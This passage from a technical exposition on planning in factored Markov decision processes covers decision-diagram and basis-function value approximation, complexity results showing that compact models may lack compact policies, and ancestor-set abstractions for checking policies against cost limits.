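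Neither trees nor diagrams help when most states have different values. A problem called Expon has $n$ binary variables and $n$ actions. Action $k$ switches variable $k$ on if all the earlier variables are on, and switches those earlier ones off. The only reward comes when every variable is on. The best policy steps through all the binary numbers in order, so every state is a different number of steps from the goal and has a different discounted value. The model is small, but the value diagram needs $2^n$ leaves. On a version with 12 variables, SPUDD took somewhat less than ten times as long as ordinary value iteration.

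One remedy is to merge leaves whose values are close. *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 2000) extends SPUDD with an approximate version that does this. But a diagram with $k$ leaves can still represent only $k$ values, so as the number of states grows, each leaf has to cover more states whose true values differ.

### A value function made of small pieces

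A sum can represent many more values than it has terms. With 40 yes-or-no variables and a separate weight for each, a sum can give a different value to each of 1.1 trillion states. Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, kept the value function in this additive form by projecting it back onto the allowed sums after each backup. Guestrin and colleagues write it as

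$$V(s) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(s),$$

where each *basis function* $h_j$ depends on a few variables. The designer chooses the basis functions and the planner computes the weights $w_j$.

Their simpler algorithm starts from a linear program for the exact value function, with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\min_V \sum_s \alpha(s) V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a.$$

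Any function that meets the constraints is at least as high as the optimal value in every state, so minimizing the weighted total gives the optimal value. The choice of positive weights $\alpha(s)$ does not affect the exact answer. Substituting the sum for $V$ leaves only a few unknowns, the $w_j$, but there is still one constraint for every pair of state and action, or about 45 trillion for the ring of 40 computers with 41 actions.

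Backprojection gives every constraint a simple form. If $g_j^a$ is the backprojection of $h_j$ under action $a$, all the constraints for that action together say that

$$0 \ge \max_s \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_j w_j \big(\gamma\, g_j^a(s) - h_j(s)\big) \Big].$$

The bracket is a sum of functions of a few variables each. A method called *variable elimination* can find the maximum of such a sum without going through the states. Take four binary variables and the function

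$$f_1(x_1,x_2) + f_2(x_2,x_3) + f_3(x_3,x_4) + f_4(x_4,x_1).$$

Only the last two terms involve $x_4$. For each of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_3$, the method finds the better value of $x_4$ and records the result as a new function $e_1(x_1,x_3)$. It then eliminates $x_3$ in the same way from $f_2 + e_1$, which gives $e_2(x_1,x_2)$, and finally maximises $f_1 + e_2$ over the four remaining combinations. Going through all 16 states takes 48 additions and 15 comparisons, 63 operations in all. Elimination takes 20 additions and 11 comparisons. (Guestrin and colleagues, who use an equivalent sum as their example, give a total of 23, which seems to leave out most of the comparisons.)

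In the linear program the weights are still unknown, so the planner can't compute these maxima in advance. It adds them as further unknowns instead. For each combination of $x_1$ and $x_3$ there is an unknown $u_{x_1 x_3}$, with one constraint for each value of $x_4$:

$$u_{x_1 x_3} \ge f_3(x_3,x_4) + f_4(x_4,x_1).$$

The unknown must be at least the true maximum and can equal it, so the new constraints permit exactly the same weights as the old ones. With four variables, there are 20 constraints (8 for eliminating $x_4$, 8 for $x_3$ and 4 for the last step), which is more than the original 16. But the four functions link the variables in a ring, and a ring of $n$ variables needs only $8(n-2)+4$ constraints. For 40 variables, that is 308 instead of 1.1 trillion.

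The saving depends on how the functions overlap. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of variables in the largest intermediate function, which depends on the order in which variables are eliminated. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though simple rules often work well. Another option, the *cutting-plane* method, is to solve the program with only some of the constraints, search for a violated one, add it and repeat. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* applies similar linear programming, including cutting-plane methods, to models that mix discrete and continuous variables.

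### How the choice of basis functions affects the policy

The ring of computers comes from a planning benchmark called SysAdmin. At each step, an administrator can reboot one machine, which guarantees that it works at the next step, and earns a reward for every working machine. A ring of four is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the reward is 1 per working machine per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and each machine's neighbour is the one before it in the ring. Working machines fail with the same probabilities as in the larger ring. A failed machine that isn't rebooted recovers with probability 0.0475 if its neighbour works and 0.0238 otherwise.

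The obvious basis has a constant and one function per machine, equal to 1 if the machine works. With equal weights $\alpha$ on all states, the linear program gives

V ≈ 30.66 + 1.75 × (number of working machines).

| Failed machines | Estimated value | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.64 | 37.33 |
| one | 35.90 | 35.44 |
| two, next to each other | 34.15 | 32.26 |
| two, opposite each other | 34.15 | 30.84 |
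| three | 32.40 | 28.41 |
| all four | 30.66 | 25.79 |

The constraints guarantee that the estimate is too high everywhere, and the error is largest when many machines are down. The estimate is also the same for both arrangements of two failures, even though opposite failures are worse because they endanger two working machines, while adjacent failures endanger only one.

This leads to a wrong decision. A planner that uses the estimate picks the reboot that adds most to the expected number of working machines at the next step. That favours a failed machine whose neighbour has also failed, because it is the least likely to recover by itself. So if machines 1 and 2 are down, the planner reboots machine 2. Machine 3 has a 0.525 chance of failing, because its neighbour is down now. If it fails, machines 1 and 3 are likely to be left in the bad opposite arrangement. The best policy reboots machine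 1, which tends to leave machines 2 and 3 down side by side. With basis functions for neighbouring pairs of machines, the estimate could differ between the two arrangements.

The mistake costs little here. Even from the state with two adjacent failures, the resulting policy earns only about 0.8 less than the optimal 32.26, provided it breaks ties in the better way. In a large problem, though, nobody knows the optimal value, and the planner needs a bound that it can compute from the estimate. The usual bound uses the *Bellman error* $\varepsilon$, the largest change that one exact backup would make to the estimate in any state. The policy's loss is then at most

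$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the four machines, $\varepsilon$ is 1.42, which occurs in the state with opposite failures, so the bound is 25.5. The bound is correct but gives little assurance, because it is large relative to the policy's value of about 32.

Computing $\varepsilon$ in a large problem requires another maximum over all states. Guestrin and colleagues can still find this maximum by variable elimination if each action affects only a few variables. The policy is then a *decision list*, a sequence of conditions on a few variables, each paired with an action. The planner takes the action paired with the first condition that holds. In a network with a central server and a ring of clients, following the list means fixing the server if it is down, and otherwise fixing any other machine that is down.

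The linear program offers no general guarantee about the policy before it is solved. Its answer also depends on the weights $\alpha$, which control where a close fit matters most. Guestrin and colleagues' second algorithm is a form of policy iteration that minimises the largest one-step error directly. If it converges, as it did in all their experiments, that error is the $\varepsilon$ in the bound. Both algorithms are limited by the basis, since no weighted sum of the basis functions can express a difference that those functions leave out.

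To account for a cost limit, we can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. The result is still a sum of local functions, so the same algorithms apply, but the bound then covers only the combined score. A policy that loses 2 units of that score might deliver fewer parcels or overheat the motor more often, and we can determine which only by calculating its expected cost separately.

### Results on larger networks

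Guestrin and colleagues solved SysAdmin-type problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. On a one-way ring, the running time of their policy iteration grew roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of machines times the number of actions. They could compare results with the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines. On a star-shaped network with a server and up to six clients, the estimated value was off by 12%, but the policy was optimal. On a ring of eight with pair functions in the basis, the estimate was off by about 10% and the policy's value was 6% below the optimum.

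Their linear program was much faster than their policy iteration. With the same basis, policy iteration sometimes gave slightly better policies. But when the linear program used functions of three neighbouring machines, it still finished sooner than policy iteration with single-machine functions, and it found a better policy. Someone with limited computing time would probably do best to start with the linear program and use the time on a richer basis.

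Guestrin and colleagues also compared their method with an approximate planner based on decision diagrams, which they tuned with help from two of its developers. On Expon, the diagrams grew exponentially, while their own method found the optimal policy in polynomial time, using a basis of one function per variable plus a constant. On the companion problem Linear, whose value function has only $n+1$ different values, both methods found the same policy and the diagram planner was faster. On a harder version of SysAdmin, where machines also run jobs that a reboot destroys, the two methods performed similarly up to four or five machines. Beyond that, the diagram planner became slower and its policies worse. These benchmarks have many loosely connected parts, which suits a value function approximated as a sum, and Guestrin and colleagues say they chose the problems for that structure.

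Elimination over a sum of plain tables can also take exponential time. This happens in a network where every other machine can send faults to a central one, but only one does so at each step, because the central machine has all the others as parents. A version that uses rules instead of tables solves the same problem in polynomial time because it exploits the fact that only the selected sender matters.

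### When the value splits exactly

Whether a sum of local functions is a good approximation was for a long time mostly a matter of trial and error. Ride-hailing companies such as DiDi and Lyft add up a separate value for each driver, with good results, although drivers compete for the same orders. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, found an exact condition for a fixed policy. Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and the total reward is the sum of a reward for each. The value splits into $V_A(s_A) + V_B(s_B)$ for every such reward if and only if the transition probabilities under the policy have the form

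$$P(s_A', s_B' \mid s_A, s_B) = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)}(s_A' \mid s_A)\, P_B^{(j)}(s_B' \mid s_B), \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1.$$

If they don't, the components are *entangled*, a name taken from an analogous definition in quantum physics. Unlike in the quantum case, the weights $x_j$ may be negative.

The delivery robot shows that components can be correlated without being entangled. Let A be the motor and fan, and B the load, position and target. If the robot chooses uniformly at random among its six actions, the formula holds with one term per action and $x_j = 1/6$. The motor tends to heat up when the robot changes position, so A and B are correlated, but neither component's present state affects the other's next state. If the robot instead rests whenever its motor is hot, the motor's temperature affects the robot's next position, and no such formula exists. A sensible policy for avoiding overheating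 will therefore usually entangle A and B, even though the model itself keeps them separate.

For entangled systems, Chen and Peng measure the distance to the nearest transition matrix of this form and show that it bounds the error of splitting the value. They apply this to *index policies*, which score each component based on its own state and act on those with the highest scores. With $N$ components, the error under a widely used class of index policies grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. If the total value grows in proportion to $N$, the relative error shrinks as the system gets larger. The distance can be estimated from simulated runs, so a designer can check whether splitting the value into a sum is reasonable before relying on it. This method helps evaluate a given policy but does not provide a way to find a good one.

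### Planning from sampled runs

A factored model is easy to simulate even when its value function is very complicated. For each variable, the program looks up the row for the current values of the variable's parents and draws the next value from that row. One step takes six draws for the delivery robot and 40 for the 40-machine ring. Arrows within a time step only require the program to draw parents before their children.

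The number of runs needed to evaluate a policy doesn't depend on the number of states. Suppose a designer wants to estimate the probability that the motor becomes hot during a 50-step run, to within 0.01 and with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, $\ln(2/0.05)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400, independent runs are enough. For the robot, that is 5.5 million draws, which take a computer seconds at most. The policy can be anything that outputs an action, including a neural network, so simulation can also check cost separately, which the bound for a combined score does not do. Rare events are harder to measure. If a disaster happens in one run out of 100,000, there is an 83% chance that none of the 18,400 runs contains it.

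Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one. A *tree search* simulates actions from the robot's current state, samples their outcomes, and picks the action with the best estimated result. After the robot acts, the search starts again from the new state. This avoids computing a plan for states that never occur, but the tree grows quickly with depth. With six actions and five sampled outcomes for each, a tree four steps deep has 810,000 branches, and one ten steps deep has about $6 \times 10^{14}$. Practical programs explore promising branches more often than others and stop when time runs out.

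With learned policies, this computation happens during training. *Vejde* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2025) turns each state into a graph that connects objects, such as computers, to the facts about them. A neural network passes information along the graph's edges and outputs a probability for each action. Because the neural network uses the same parameters for all objects of a type, a policy trained on a small network of computers can run on a larger one. This is an advantage over the tree, diagram and weighted-sum methods, which have to recompute the policy when the number of variables changes.

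Nyberg and Johnson tested the system on eight problem domains written in RDDL, with ten problems in each, and kept some of the problems out of training. On average, the policies did about as well on the new problems as on the training ones. Policies trained by trial and error scored close to ordinary neural networks trained separately on each problem, but did no better than acting at random or doing nothing on two of the eight domains. On all but one domain, they scored lower than Prost, a tree-search planner that uses the model while it acts.

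The comparison suggests that a planner with an accurate factored model still benefits from searching with it before each action, if time allows. A trained network chooses actions much faster, which matters for a robot that has to act several times a second. Neither method comes with a bound like the one from the Bellman error, so evidence that its policy respects a cost limit has to come from simulated runs, and that evidence is only as reliable as the model used to generate them.

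## Why a compact model may have no compact solution

Every planning method described so far breaks down on some factored models. Better algorithms will help in some of these cases, but no algorithm is fast on all factored MDPs.

A good policy for a factored MDP can be hard to compute, too long to write down, and hard to check against a cost limit. These are separate claims that rest on different assumptions. Graph colouring differs in the last two respects. The task is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a colouring in every network that has one, but a colouring is short to write down, and anyone can check it link by link.

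### How hard it is to find a policy

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP allows exponential time. P lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class.

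Planning in a flat model, which lists every state, can be done in time polynomial in the size of the model. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the problem is P-complete, which suggests that running many processors in parallel would not speed it up greatly. But a factored description of the same problem can be exponentially shorter, so an algorithm that goes through all the states can take time exponential in the length of that description.

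*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proved that in general no method can avoid this. With a factored model, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability is EXP-complete if the number of steps is unlimited. It is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps can grow only polynomially with the length of the description.

The smaller class is enough for short horizons because a planner can save memory by taking more time. To find the value of a state, it tries each action and each possible next state in turn, evaluating each next state the same way with one fewer step left. With a horizon of 50, it holds only about 50 states in memory at once, though it may follow an astronomical number of branches.

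Only the EXP result is unconditional. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every factored planning problem, even if P equals NP. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, though most researchers believe they are. The *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) therefore calls PSPACE-complete problems "probably intractable" and reserves "provably intractable" for harder ones.

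The unconditional result also depends on very long runs. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows how to turn a discounted reward into a probability of reaching a goal, but the hard cases may need a discount factor exponentially close to 1. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards after the first 100 steps make up less than 0.003% of the largest possible total, so a planner can ignore them. In that case, the PSPACE result is more relevant.

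A cost limit cannot make the general problem easier. Ordinary planning is the special case in which every cost is zero.

### When every good policy is too long to write down

A problem can be very hard and still have a short answer. *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (Liberatore, 2002) gives the example of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. The answer is a single bit, but no algorithm can find it for every program. The results on computation therefore leave open whether every factored MDP has a short optimal policy that is merely hard to find.

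*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that, under a standard assumption, some compact models have no compact solution. The proof uses an *Arthur–Merlin game*. Arthur, who has limited computing time and a coin, must judge whether a statement is true. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince him that it is. Arthur sends random challenges, Merlin answers them, and after polynomially many rounds Arthur accepts or rejects the statement. If the statement is true, Merlin can always convince Arthur. If it is false, Arthur rejects it with overwhelming probability, however Merlin answers. Every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind.

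Allender and colleagues turn the game into a factored MDP in which Merlin is the decision-maker and Arthur is the environment. The state is the complete contents of Arthur's memory, with one variable per bit. The statement is part of the starting state, so a single MDP covers all statements of a given length. Merlin has two actions, 0 and 1, which set the next bit of his answer. The action has no effect at steps where Arthur flips a coin or calculates.

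This MDP meets the usual conditions for a compact model. Arthur is a Turing machine, a simple computer with a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Suppose each cell's variables record its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. The next contents of a cell then depend only on that cell and its two neighbours, so the number of parents per variable doesn't grow with the length of the tape. The reward depends on only one bit, which records whether Arthur has accepted. If an accepting run is worth 1, the best expected reward is the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly. This probability is 1 for a true statement and close to 0 for a false one.

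Now suppose a small circuit of logic gates could compute a good policy for this MDP. Anyone who had the circuit could replace Merlin with it, simulate the game many times, and declare the statement true if Arthur ever accepted. A policy that earned only a tenth of the best possible reward would be enough. Arthur would then accept a true statement with probability at least 0.1 in each game, so the chance that he never accepted in 100 games would be at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the probability that Arthur accepts a false statement is at most one in a million per game, the chance that he ever accepts it in 100 games is at most 0.0001.

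This procedure uses random numbers. With enough repetitions, its chance of error for each statement of $n$ bits falls below $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ such statements, so at least one list of random numbers gives the right answer for all of them. That list can be built into the circuit, which then needs no randomness.

Every problem in PSPACE would then have small circuits. The class P/poly contains the problems that have circuits of polynomial size, with a separate circuit for each input length, even if no one could find those circuits. Few complexity theorists believe that PSPACE lies inside P/poly. If it doesn't, for some of these MDPs no circuit of polynomial size computes a policy within any given polynomial factor of the optimum.

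This rules out small neural networks as well as small trees and diagrams, since circuits can simulate all of them. It also rules out a compact value function. When Merlin has to choose a bit, each choice leads to exactly one next state, so a small policy could choose by comparing the values that such a function gives the two next states.

The same argument applies to cost limits. Let a run cost 1 if Arthur rejects and 0 otherwise, and set the limit on expected cost at 0.1. From any starting state with a true statement, Merlin's perfect policy has zero cost. But if a small circuit met the limit from every such state, PSPACE would again be contained in P/poly. Unless that containment holds, a safe policy can exist even though every small policy breaks the limit from some starting state.

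Liberatore reached a similar conclusion independently, with a model that is easier to picture. A long series of random actions writes out a logical formula with $n$ variables. The policy then has to bet on whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Betting that it isn't earns a reward of 1, while betting that it is leads to a random assignment, which earns $2 \cdot 2^n$ if it makes the formula true and nothing otherwise. If $k$ of the $2^n$ assignments work, the expected reward for the second bet is $2k$, which is at least 2 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. The optimal policy therefore has to solve the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem in NP, for every formula that might come up.

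A small circuit for that policy would put NP inside P/poly and collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, to its second level. Liberatore's result covers only exactly optimal policies. Allender and colleagues also rule out small circuits for approximately optimal policies, under an assumption that is weaker because PSPACE contains NP.

AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory in 2026, but these do not settle whether PSPACE lies inside P/poly. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two of them. One is the November proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which shows that certain polynomials have no small circuits made of additions and multiplications. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that such a circuit must be correct for any input numbers. An ordinary computer has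 more room for shortcuts because it can manipulate zeros and ones in any way.

The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. That allows for faster algorithms than most experts expected, but not necessarily polynomial-time ones. Aaronson still put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough here, because P/poly allows circuits that no efficient algorithm could find. None of this affects the EXP result for planning.

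### A model that flips two bits

In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) describe a model small enough to check by hand. The state of their *parity MDP* is a string of $n$ bits. Each action specifies two positions and flips the bits there, or does nothing if the positions are the same. The reward is 1 at every step that begins with all bits at zero, and the horizon is $n$.

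For a given action, each bit's next value depends only on its present value, so the model is very simple. But every action either changes the number of ones by two or leaves it unchanged, so a string can reach all zeros if and only if it has an even number of ones. With ten bits, a state with four ones gets there in two steps and earns 8, while a state with five ones earns nothing. A state's value therefore shows whether its number of ones is even or odd, which is called its *parity*.

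Zhu and colleagues use this to show that the value function needs a much larger circuit than the model. They consider circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and a number of layers that stays fixed as $n$ grows. Such circuits can compute the transitions and rewards with polynomial size, but they need exponential size to compute parity.

The gap exists only for circuits of constant depth. If the number of layers may grow with the number of bits, a chain of nine gates can compute the parity of ten bits, with each gate combining one more bit with the result so far. A decision tree for the ten-bit value function needs 1,024 leaves, because changing any one bit turns a positive value into zero or zero into a positive value. An algebraic decision diagram needs only 55 tests, because it can merge all branches that have the same number of ones so far.

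Weighted sums of basis functions approximate this model's values poorly, even when each basis function can depend on up to eight of the ten bits. If the planner chooses the weights to minimise the average squared error over all states, the best fit is half of $10 - k/2$, where $k$ is the number of ones. This fit gives 4 for a state with four ones, whose true value is 8, and 3.75 for a state with five ones, whose true value is 0.

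Yet the best policy is simply to flip the first 1 and the last 1. This takes every solvable state to all zeros as quickly as possible, and a constant-depth circuit can compute the policy. A complicated value function therefore doesn't prove that the policy is complicated. Allender and colleagues' theorem is much stronger in this respect, because it applies to policies and to circuits of any depth.

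### Checking a policy against a cost limit

Suppose the model and a policy are given, and the only task is to decide whether the expected cost is above a limit. Littman and colleagues proved that a problem of this kind is complete for the complexity class PP, even for a plan with a single action. PP contains the problems that a fast randomised program can answer correctly more than half of the time, even if only slightly more. It lies between NP and PSPACE.

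The proof starts from a logical formula. The single action sets each variable to true or false by a fair coin flip, and arrows within the time step then determine whether the formula is true. If the cost is 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the fraction of assignments that make it true. Deciding whether the expected cost exceeds 0.5 therefore means deciding whether a majority of assignments make the formula true, which is a standard PP-complete problem. Even deciding whether the expected cost is zero amounts to solving satisfiability.

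The result still holds for policies written as compact decision trees, and for policies that randomise, as long as the number of steps is polynomial. For plans that can loop indefinitely, checking becomes PSPACE-complete, even with one action and no randomness. For example, a fault might occur only when a 60-bit counter overflows, which would take more than 36 billion years at one step per second.

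Checking a policy over a limited number of steps is probably easier than finding one, since PP is probably smaller than PSPACE. This is another reason to expect that some optimal policies are long. If short ones always existed, a planner could guess one and check it, so every problem in PSPACE would reduce to one round of guessing followed by a PP check. Liberatore notes that an older technique of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis leads to this consequence, which complexity theorists also consider unlikely.

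In practice, nobody needs to know an expected cost to the last decimal place. With a known model, a designer can estimate it from simulated runs, just as for the probability of a hot motor. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1 and the horizon is $H$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$N = \frac{H^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

as a sufficient number of runs for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For a horizon of 50, an error of 0.5 and a confidence of 99.9%, that is 2,500 × 7.6 / 0.5, or about 38,000 runs.

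This does not contradict the PP result, because the hard cases have expected costs extremely close to the limit. With 30 variables in the formula, one additional satisfying assignment can raise the expected cost from exactly 0.5 to 0.5000000009. Telling these two costs apart by sampling would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ runs, far more than the roughly one billion possible assignments. A designer can avoid such cases by leaving a margin. If the limit is 5, for example, 38,000 runs are enough when the designer accepts only policies whose estimated cost is at most 4.5. However, this rule may reject some policies that meet the limit.

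Rare events with high costs take many more runs to estimate. If the cost of a run can reach 10,000 instead of 50, the same accuracy takes about 1.5 billion runs by this formula. To show with 99.9% confidence that an accident happens in at most one run out of a billion, a designer would need 6.9 billion simulated runs without an accident. Sampling dangerous runs more often can reduce this number, but only if the designer has some idea of how accidents happen. In the worst case, finding out whether an accident is possible at all is as hard as satisfiability.

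### What worst-case results mean for real models

These theorems are about what happens as models grow, and they do not show that any particular model is hard. The delivery robot has 24,000 states, and a computer can easily store a value for each of them. The hard models are also unusual, because Allender and colleagues designed their variables to simulate a computer running a program. Variables that describe a motor, a battery and a fan do not do this, and the algorithms in the previous section work well on many models whose parts interact loosely.

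A designer can't tell an easy model from a hard one by counting parents. Allender and colleagues' MDPs are hard even though each variable has a constant number of parents and the reward depends on a single bit. Systems that coordinate many machines or keep long queues of tasks may be closer to these cases than a single robot is. If a small neural network performs badly on such a system, more training may not help, because there may be no network of that size that performs well.

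One response is to look for the best short policy instead of the best policy overall. For factored models, Littman and colleagues show that limiting the plan's size reduces the problem's complexity from EXP to PSPACE, or lower if the plan has no loops. For flat models, the same limit makes planning harder, because a short plan may have to take the same action in states that call for different ones. The designer can search for a short policy with any method that seems to work, then estimate by simulation how well the resulting policy performs. Liberatore suggests working out only the next action, carrying it out, and planning again from the resulting state. This avoids storing a long policy, but choosing each action can be as hard as the original planning problem.

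Many algorithms that learn a factored model from data assume that a planner is available. Their guarantees limit the number of observations the algorithms need, but not the computing time.

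## Finding the variables a cost limit depends on

Even when planning for a whole system is hard, the part of the model that determines the cost may be small. Simão and colleagues find this part by following the arrows of the network backwards:

1. Start with the variables in the cost function.
2. Add the parents of these variables under every action.
3. Repeat step 2 for the new variables until nothing new appears.
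4. Ignore all the other variables.

The variables that remain are the *ancestor set* of the cost. According to the network, no other variable can influence the cost, however many time steps pass. If the network has arrows between variables in the same time step, step 2 must add those parents too. The search takes at most one round per variable and uses only the lists of parents, without examining any states.

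For the delivery robot, the cost depends only on the motor temperature T. The parents of T are T itself and the fan F, whose only parent is itself, so the search stops there. The safety model has 3 × 2 = 6 states instead of 24,000. Under each action, it needs 12 parameters for the motor and 2 for the fan, which makes 84 for all six actions instead of 98,484. With a horizon of 50, a linear program for a cost limit that covers only the safety model has 1,800 unknowns instead of 7.2 million.

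*Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, by Dearden and Boutilier, describes an earlier version of this search from the 1990s. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee, with six yes-or-no variables: whether the robot is in the office, has coffee, has an umbrella and is wet, whether it is raining, and whether the user has coffee. The search starts from whether the user has coffee, then adds whether the robot has coffee and whether it is in the office, which leaves 8 states out of 64. Dearden and Boutilier wanted a good plan quickly, so they left out a small penalty for getting wet. When they include wetness at the start, the search brings in all six variables. A designer who wants to guarantee a cost limit has to start from every variable in the cost function, however small its contribution.

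Engineers who verify chips and software use the same idea, called *cone-of-influence reduction*. Before checking whether a design can violate a property, they remove every variable that cannot affect that property.

### What merged states must have in common

An *abstraction* is a map $\phi$ that merges full states into a smaller set. Ignoring variables is one way to do this. For the robot, $\phi(s)$ keeps the values of T and F and discards the rest. An abstraction is *cost-preserving* if any two states with $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ satisfy

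$$C(s_1,a) = C(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z} P(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

for every action $a$ and every merged state $z$. The two states must have the same immediate cost and the same probabilities for the next merged state, but their rewards may differ.

Simão and colleagues call such an abstraction "cost-model-irrelevant". They adapted the term from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, who defined five types of abstraction for ordinary MDPs. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the five types and what happens when a planner solves the merged model:

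| What merged states have in common | Is the best policy for the merged model also best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of the next merged state | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Weaker conditions for merging states can allow more states to be merged. In a small grid world with four variables, Walsh and colleagues find that the values of all actions under the best policy depend on three variables, the best action and its value depend on two, and the best action alone depends on one. But planning with only that one variable gives a worse policy.

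The cost-preserving condition is the first row's condition with cost in place of reward. Conditions that refer only to the best policy would be too weak for a cost limit. The policy with the lowest expected cost may be to rest all day, and two states can have the same cost for resting but different costs for driving. Since a cost limit lets the robot accept some cost in exchange for reward, the model must also give the right cost for driving.

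### Why the ancestor set works

Let $K$ be the ancestor set, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two states that agree on every variable in $K$. Every term of the cost function involves only variables in $K$, so the two states have the same cost under each action.

For the transition probabilities, take a merged state $z$, which gives a value $z_i$ to each variable in $K$. Summing the product formula over all the next states that match $z$ gives

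$$\sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = z} P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i \in K} P\big(z_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i', a\big) \times \sum_{\text{ignored values}}\ \prod_{i \notin K} P\big(x_i' \mid \text{parents of } X_i', a\big).$$

The sum on the right equals 1, as in a backprojection. The product over $K$ depends on $s$ only through the parents of variables in $K$. Those parents are also in $K$, because the search adds the parents of every variable in $K$. The result is therefore the same for $s_1$ and $s_2$, which proves that the abstraction is cost-preserving. Simão and colleagues give this proof in the supplement to their paper, and Dearden and Boutilier prove a similar result for their own search.

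Next, we show that the small model gives the right expected cost. Consider a policy that depends only on the kept variables and the time, and let $\pi_t(a \mid z)$ be its probability of choosing action $a$ with $t$ steps left. Let $W_t(s)$ be the expected cost of the remaining $t$ steps in the full model, and let $\bar W_t(z)$ be the same quantity in the small model, whose costs and probabilities are $\bar C$ and $\bar P$. We claim that $W_t(s) = \bar W_t(\phi(s))$ in every state.

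With no steps left, both sides are zero. If the claim holds for $t-1$ steps, then

$$\begin{aligned} W_t(s) &= \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid \phi(s)) \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t-1}(s') \Big] \\ &= \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid \phi(s)) \Big[ \bar C(\phi(s),a) + \sum_{z'} \bar P(z' \mid \phi(s),a)\, \bar W_{t-1}(z') \Big] = \bar W_t(\phi(s)). \end{aligned}$$

The second line groups the next states by merged state. $W_{t-1}$ has the same value for every state in a group, and the cost-preserving condition gives the group's probability. By induction, the claim holds for any number of steps. So if the policy depends only on T and F, the robot's six-state model gives exactly the same expected cost as the full model.

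### Policies that depend on ignored variables

That proviso fails if the robot's decision to drive depends on its target. In that case, $\phi(s)$ doesn't determine the probabilities of the actions, so the first line of the proof no longer holds.

The two-state motor from the start shows how large the error can be. Driving with a cool motor makes it hot with probability 0.4, and driving with a hot motor costs 1. Suppose the robot starts with a cool motor and is equally likely to have a long trip, on which it drives for two steps, or a short one, on which it rests for two steps. The length of the trip doesn't affect how the motor heats, so the ancestor set leaves it out. The true expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A designer who knows only that the robot drives half the time might enter a driving probability of 0.5 at each step. The small model then gives a 0.2 probability of a hot motor at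 the second step, followed by a 0.5 probability of driving, for an expected cost of 0.1. This is half the true figure because a hot motor means the robot is on a long trip and will certainly drive again.

The small model gives the right answer with the right action frequencies, which are 0.5 at the first step and 1 at the second step if the motor is hot. Every policy in the full model has a counterpart in the small model with the same expected cost. At each step and in each merged state, the counterpart takes each action as often as the original policy does on average. But calculating these averages requires the full model or simulated runs of it. Simão and colleagues express this link as a linear program in which the small model's occupancy measure is a sum over the full model's. Their learning algorithm, AlwaysSafe, builds on this program.

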